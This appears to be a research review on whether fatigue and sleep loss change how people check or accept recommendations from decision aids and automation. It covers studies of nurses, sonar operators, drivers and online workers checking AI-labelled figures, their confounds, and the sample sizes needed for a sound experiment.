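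A recommendation works like a default only if accepting it takes less effort than rejecting it. Drug alerts usually don't meet this condition, and neither did the circles in the Navy sonar study, because accepting a circle saved the operator no work.

### The shrinking effect of ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues took their explanation from ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited resource. Muraven and Baumeister set out the theory in 2000, asking whether self-control tires with use, as a muscle does. In a typical experiment, people do a task that demands self-control and then a second task, and researchers compare them with people whose first task was easy. In 2008, Vohs and colleagues extended the idea to decisions, reporting that people tolerated less pain after making a series of choices between consumer goods.

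A 2010 meta-analysis by Hagger and colleagues put the average effect at d = 0.62, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations between the groups. If that were right, a randomly chosen person from the depleted group would do worse than one from the comparison group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Researchers are more likely to publish experiments that work, which inflates an average like this. Carter and McCullough tried to correct for this in 2013 and got estimates between −0.10 and 0.25, according to Glöckner. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same preregistered experiment with 2,142 people. The effect was 0.04, which lowers the 67% to 51%. In another test, published in 2021, Vohs and colleagues found an effect of 0.06 across 36 laboratories and 3,531 people. Neither result was statistically significant.

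Glöckner converted the original parole decline into the same units and got 1.96, about three times the 2010 estimate and almost 50 times the 2016 one. If depletion is no stronger in parole hearings than in the laboratory, it can't have caused a decline that large. The best reply is that a morning of parole hearings may be much more exhausting than a few minutes of effort in a laboratory. A fair test of decision fatigue would therefore have to study people doing long, demanding work.

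### Swedish nurses at the end of a shift

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, studied nurses at Sweden's medical advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care. One of the researchers, Emil Persson, had earlier reported a pattern that looked like decision fatigue at an orthopaedic clinic, which booked surgery for about 40% of the first patients in a half-day but only 20% of the last.

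The researchers explored 203,100 older cases to decide which comparisons would be fair. A journal then approved their plan before they could access the data for the main study, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Setting the plan in advance matters because almost any change during a day can look like decision fatigue afterwards. In the Israeli military clinics, both a fall in sick leave and a rise in referrals looked like decision fatigue.

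The advice line data also had a misleading pattern. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. People probably call about different problems in the evening, when ordinary clinics are closed, so the rise may not mean that tired nurses play safe.

To avoid this problem, Andersson and colleagues compared nurses answering calls during the same part of the afternoon. Nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours on average and had handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been at work for just over half an hour and had handled about four. Callers reached whichever nurse was free, so both groups should have received similar cases. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after a break.

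They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings and would more often choose their personal default, the rating that each nurse gave most often for that type of call:

| Comparison | Choosing the usual rating (odds ratio) | Urgency (difference in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| End of shift vs start of shift | 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.10) |
| Before a break vs after it | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

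The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals. If fresh nurses chose their usual rating for 50% of calls, an odds ratio of 1.07 would mean that tired nurses chose it for about 52%, and the top of the range would mean about 55%. Before a break, both differences were in the opposite direction to the prediction. Nurses also consulted a colleague or an outside expert about as often when they were tired as when they were fresh, which is some evidence that they were not skipping checks.

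Andersson and colleagues report Bayes factors of at least 22 in favour of no effect in all four tests. These factors overstate the evidence because the analysis treated even a 22,000-fold increase in the odds of choosing the usual rating as quite plausible. As a result, a small real effect would have counted as evidence for no effect.

The researchers designed the study to detect an odds ratio of 1.5 or a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. A rough recalculation that treats effects of that size as typical still favours no effect by about 10 to 1 or more in the comparisons around breaks. In the comparisons between shifts, it favours no effect by only about 2 to 1 for usual ratings, and the evidence on urgency is close to even. The main tests also used only 2,779 to 9,648 calls each, because most calls did not fit either comparison.

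The study is still good evidence against a large effect. If six hours of difficult calls had changed nurses' decisions as much as the parole study implied, the shift comparison would have shown it clearly. A small effect remains possible, as does a larger one in people who are short of sleep, because these comparisons concern hours of work rather than sleep loss.

The study provides less evidence about reliance on automation, because the researchers had no data on how the nurses used the decision support system that guided them through the caller's symptoms. A tired nurse might have followed the system more closely and given the same rating as before. Her personal default came from her own habits and could easily differ from what the software suggested.

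### Is correcting the aid worth the effort?

Decision fatigue doesn't depend on ego depletion. Andersson and colleagues based their predictions on an economic theory in which people weigh the effort of gathering information against its benefit, and fatigue makes that effort more burdensome. This resembles the effort-conservation view of why tired people might stop checking an aid.

In the simplest model, a person checks a recommendation if the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the value of catching the error, exceeds the effort of checking. Suppose an aid is wrong 5% of the time and catching an error is worth 100 points to the operator, so a check is worth 5 points on average. If checking takes 3 points of effort when she is rested and 6 when she is tired, she will check only when rested. If the aid is wrong 10% of the time, she will check in either state.

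On this account, fatigue changes behaviour only when checking is barely worthwhile, so studies of different jobs could easily disagree. However, researchers rarely know the effort and benefits of checking in advance, and they can choose values afterwards to fit almost any result.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) directly varied the effort needed to reject an AI's answer. They asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves but presented them as an AI's. Half the participants could reject a wrong figure with a click, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

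The extra work of having to enter a correction made participants reject fewer of the AI's figures and accept more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this result as evidence that mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But these participants also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not fall. In the terms used for the Navy operators, misuse of the AI rose and disuse of it fell.

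Effort may not be the only reason. To enter a correction, a participant had to find a better number in the table, and someone who couldn't find one might have realised that the AI was right. For one table, the AI's figure was correct, but recognising that required specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Having to supply an alternative could prevent many mistaken rejections on a table like that.

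The experiment gave less support to the other half of the theory, that people check more when checking is rewarded. Some participants were offered a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this made no meaningful difference. The test was weak, because a one-in-ten chance of the bonus was worth only about 7.5 pence on average. Participants' attitudes mattered more than the bonus or the extra work, and those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors.

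Beck and colleagues did not vary how tired participants were. Each participant checked only ten tables, which took about nine minutes at the average pace. The researchers acknowledge that this may have been too short for fatigue to matter. They suggest that entering corrections might feel more demanding as a task goes on, leading people to accept more errors. Their software did not record the order in which each person saw the tables, so they could not check whether this had begun to happen.

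The same task would work well in a sleep laboratory. Researchers could give it to rested people and to people who had been awake all night, again requiring half of each group to enter a correction when they reject an answer and letting the other half reject it with one click. If tired people accept more wrong answers mainly to save effort, the increase should be larger among those who have to enter corrections. If they do so because they defer to the AI, the increase should be about the same in both halves.

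## Comparing the cases: designs, confounds and sample sizes

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, and the existing studies differ in much more than how tired people were. The table compares the main ones and includes a judgement of how well each design can show that fatigue changed how people used an aid. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes the only new entry, a simulated air traffic control task.

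| Case | Source of fatigue | Aid | What researchers measured | Result when tired | Strength of design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull life-support simulator | Night awake | Automatic controllers and alarms | Verification | Fewer readings looked up | Fair: same people tired and rested, but only 16 |
| Berlin night experiment | 20 hours awake, early morning | Diagnosis, with or without automatic repair | Acceptance, verification, takeover | Fewer wrong diagnoses accepted, more checks, some trouble with manual work | Fair: balanced order, but one aid failure each |
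| American 5 a.m. experiment | Body clock | Diagnosis and instructions | Acceptance, verification | More monitoring at first, no fewer errors | Fair: 49 people, brief training |
| Navy sonar | About 24 hours awake | Circles around possible targets | Acceptance | No clear change | Weak: trained operators, but fixed order |
| Four drones | Two monotonous hours | Recommendations | Agreement rate | Lower on the harder task | Weak: 131 students, no rested group |
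| Simulated air traffic control | Self-rated fatigue | Conflict detection | Takeover | More of the aid's misses went uncorrected | Weak: 204 students, correlation only |
| Optional driving automation | Self-rated fatigue | Full automation | Whether drivers used it | More use | Weak: correlation only |
| Takeovers in automated cars | Short sleep, monotony or waking up | Conditional automation | Takeover | Often quick if drowsy, poor control after sleep | Mixed: several small experiments |
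| Airline flights | Night work and short sleep | Autopilot and autothrottle | Investigators' findings | Unclear | Very weak: no comparison flights |
| Primary care alerts | Hour of the working day | Alerts | Acceptance | Slightly lower | Weak: huge sample, nothing randomised |
| Colonoscopy with AI | Hour or place in the schedule | Polyp marking | Detection | Conflicting | Weak on fatigue: nobody randomised the hour |
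| Swedish advice line | Hours worked | Decision support in the background | Nurses' usual ratings | No large change | Good on fatigue, but no data on use of the aid |

Only the first three experiments controlled when people were tired and also recorded what they checked. Tired people checked less in the Hull experiment and more in the other two.

### Why the results might conflict

The cases differ in whether an alarm signals the problem. Clegg and colleagues included a master alarm in the 5 a.m. experiment so that participants wouldn't miss a fault just because they weren't looking. It seems to have worked, since participants took their first diagnostic step 6.7 seconds after the alarm at 5 a.m. and 6.8 seconds after it at 5 p.m. In their other task, a red light came on without an alarm, and the early-morning group missed it more often.

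Griffiths and colleagues studied silent failures directly. Students managed simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions and had to keep aircraft from passing too close together. For half the students, the automation sent one aircraft in a conflicting pair to a new altitude. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs flying towards the same point at the same altitude, and the student decided whether to act. Both versions missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, and no alarm sounded until the aircraft were already too close.

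Every three minutes the simulation paused and students rated their fatigue from 1 to 10. When a student's recent ratings were one point above her own average, her odds of catching a conflict that the automation had missed were lower by a factor of 1.4. A student who normally caught 70% of these conflicts would then catch about 63%. Students who were more tired than the others also caught fewer.

This is the opposite of the Berlin result, and it makes sense if fatigue mainly harms attention when nothing prompts it. But Griffiths and colleagues did not induce fatigue. Fatigue and workload tended to rise together, and both predicted missed conflicts. Because the researchers analysed them separately, workload could explain some of the apparent effect of fatigue. The ratings could also have reflected how long participants had been in the session.

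A failed replication is also a reason to be wary of any single result from this task. In an earlier experiment by the same group, 102 students used the more automated version, and those who were generally less tired responded about five seconds faster to its failures when their fatigue rose. In the new study, another 102 students used the same version, and fatigue did not predict their performance at all.

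Fatigue may also impair checking less when the checking is brief and active. Berlin participants needed only about 20 seconds of clicking to check a diagnosis, and a sleepy person can usually concentrate for that long. Navy operators worked for much longer, but they were constantly scrolling, zooming and drawing boxes. Someone supervising an automated car may have nothing to do for an hour. But this difference doesn't explain why people looked up fewer readings at Hull and more at 5 a.m., because both experiments counted short, voluntary checks.

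Researchers also told participants different things about the aid. They told the Berlin and American participants that it could be wrong and that they should verify its diagnoses. According to UDV, they instead told the drivers in Braunschweig that the system would correctly identify every situation in which they had to take over. A driver who believes this has no reason to watch the road, however alert she is. No experiment in the table warned some tired people but not others, so it is hard to say how much the warning matters.

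Finally, lost sleep and dull work may affect people differently. People who have been up all night know it and may decide to be careful, while those who slept well may not think of themselves as impaired after 90 minutes of watching drones. That would fit the extra checking in Berlin, but participants in Hull checked less even though they had also been up all night.

These differences tend to occur together. The Berlin experiment had alarms, short checks and a warning, while the automated drives had long periods of inactivity and no warning to verify anything, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Repeating the Berlin experiment with the alarm switched off for half of the faults, and nothing else changed, would be more informative.

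### Does sleep loss harm simple tasks more?

A 2015 meta-analysis by Wickens, Hutchins, Laux and Sebok offers a more general explanation. It combined studies of how total sleep deprivation, restricted sleep and the body clock affect complex work. Complex performance got worse with more hours awake and more nights of short sleep, especially when people spent four hours or less in bed. But the decline was considerably smaller than that reported for simple tests of reaction time and vigilance. Clegg and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis for the finding that sleep deprivation does about three times as much harm during the body's night.

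A newer meta-analysis had results in the same direction. According to the medical news outlet AJMC (2024), one night of short sleep slowed responses on sustained attention tasks by about 29 milliseconds and added 2.7 lapses. The slowing was not statistically significant on tasks that required choosing between responses.

Performance on complex tasks may hold up better because the tasks are interesting enough to make people try harder, which is how Clegg and colleagues explain their results. Measurement could also be part of the reason, because scores on complex tasks depend heavily on skill and strategy, and variation in these can hide an effect that would show clearly in reaction times.

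Clegg and colleagues used the meta-analysis in a model of how operators deal with automation failures. The model predicts that sleep loss will do more harm to monitoring the system and noticing a failure than to diagnosing and repairing it. Several cases fit:

- At Hull, tired people monitored less but controlled the cabin about as well as before.
- In Berlin, they were slower to click a simple icon but still diagnosed almost every fault correctly when they had the aid.
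- At 5 a.m., they missed more red lights but did no worse at the harder parts of the same task.

Other cases fit this explanation poorly. Searching sonar images for rare objects is monotonous, yet the Navy operators' hit rate held steady. The 5 a.m. group monitored the life-support system more, not less. Some drowsy drivers responded to a takeover request as fast as alert ones but then drove less steadily, so their performance suffered more on the complex part of the task than on the simple part. A loud alarm may explain the fast responses, because responding to one takes no vigilance.

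The drone experiment also showed the opposite pattern to the meta-analysis, with accuracy in the second hour falling more on the difficult tank task than on the easy diamond task. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had predicted this from resource theory, which holds that demanding tasks use up attention faster. Their students were tired from the task and had not been kept awake, so the result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, but a rule about lost sleep may not apply to boredom.

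The meta-analysis also measured performance rather than reliance on an aid. The two can differ because a tired operator who can still diagnose a fault may not make the effort. If sleep loss is three times as harmful at night, studies of clinicians between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. are a poor guide to night shifts.

### What else changed along with fatigue

Practice is the most common confound, since it usually builds up along with fatigue. In the Navy experiment, the operators' false alarm rate fell from 82% at baseline to about 73% in each of the last two sessions, although they were much sleepier by then. Fatigue is unlikely to have made them better at rejecting harmless objects, so the drop is a clear sign of practice. Operators who first used the aid in the morning had a false alarm rate of 87%, compared with 77% for those who first used it in the evening, after a session without it.

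A rested group working through the same sessions would show how much of the change came from practice. Suppose tired operators accept 27% of the aid's wrong circles at first and 23% later, while the rate for rested operators falls from 27% to 17%. Fatigue would then have raised misuse by six percentage points, even though misuse fell in the tired group. Smith and colleagues had good reason not to run more overnight sessions, because the operators were available only during a short training period.

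In Braunschweig, the short sleepers were also tested at a different time of day from the other drivers, with different timing for the takeover request and a night road on the screen instead of a daylight one. With only 15 drivers in each of the four groups, the researchers could not have separated these influences statistically.

Most of the larger experiments used students. Wohleber et al. write that they needed untrained civilians to get an adequate sample, and their participants were psychology undergraduates with an average age of about 20. Professionals might check an aid's output more because they have more training and more at stake, or less because they may have seen the aid work correctly for years. It is not obvious which effect would be larger.

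Volunteers also know that someone is watching them. The Navy researchers used a webcam to see whether operators were awake during each session. People who stay up all night for a sleep experiment can guess that the researchers are looking for mistakes, and may try unusually hard to avoid them. This could account for some of the extra checking in Berlin. The Braunschweig researchers tried to reduce the problem by rating drivers' tiredness without telling them, and by saying that a computer chose the takeover times at random. Otherwise, drivers might have pretended to be tired to finish sooner.

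Laboratory rules can also make fatigue unlike fatigue at work, where many tired people would drink coffee. The Navy operators could not have caffeine or nicotine during their 24 hours awake, and the Braunschweig drivers who were short of sleep had to avoid caffeine beforehand.

Records from real workplaces avoid most of these problems because clinicians made their decisions before the study began, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour for it. But patients aren't randomly assigned to hours, so the cases and the staff can change along with fatigue. The Swedish researchers largely solved this by comparing nurses on overlapping shifts. Hospitals could study reliance on AI recommendations the same way if someone also judged whether each recommendation was right.

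### How many people would a good experiment need?

The most quoted Berlin result rests on one yes-or-no outcome per participant. Using only one failure is realistic because participants have not yet seen the aid go wrong, but comparing two percentages based on single outcomes requires many participants.

Suppose 44% of rested people follow a wrong diagnosis, as in Berlin, and fatigue lowers this to 25%. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

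n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and 7.85 is the multiplier for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. The required sample size is 7.85 × (0.246 + 0.188) ÷ 0.036, or about 95 people per group, compared with Berlin's 16.

The last column below gives the chance that groups of 16 would show a significant fall on Fisher's exact test:

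| Error rate when tired (44% when rested) | People needed per group | Chance of detecting the fall with 16 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 460 | 3% |
| 25% | 95 | 11% |
| 15% | 35 | 29% |
| 6% | 16 to 17 | 61% |

By the formula, 16 people per group are enough only if fatigue cuts the error rate from 44% to about 6%, as the Berlin researchers observed. Even with an effect that large, they would have had only about a 61% chance of a significant result, because the exact test is stricter than the formula. Harm is also hard to detect, since an experiment would need about 150 people per group to detect a rise in the error rate from 44% to 60%.

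Significant results from small groups also overstate the true effect. With 16 people in each group, the smallest significant difference is five errors in one group and none in the other, or 31 percentage points. If the true fall were 19 points, from 44% to 25%, every significant result would overstate it by at least 12 points. The 37.5-point fall in Berlin could easily be an overestimate too, even if sleepy people do make fewer of these errors.

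A study can use fewer people if the aid fails more often. Griffiths and colleagues used six failures per student, and about 37% of the variation in whether students caught them came from stable differences between students. At that level, six failures from one person give about as much information as one failure from each of two people, so the 95 people needed per group would fall to about 45.

The drawback is that people behave differently after the first failure. In the 5 a.m. experiment, the difference in monitoring disappeared once the aid had been wrong. Researchers could analyse the first failure separately, but that analysis would again need 95 people per group. Few sleep laboratories can keep that many people up all night, but six could each run the Berlin experiment with 32 participants and pool the results, for 96 per group.
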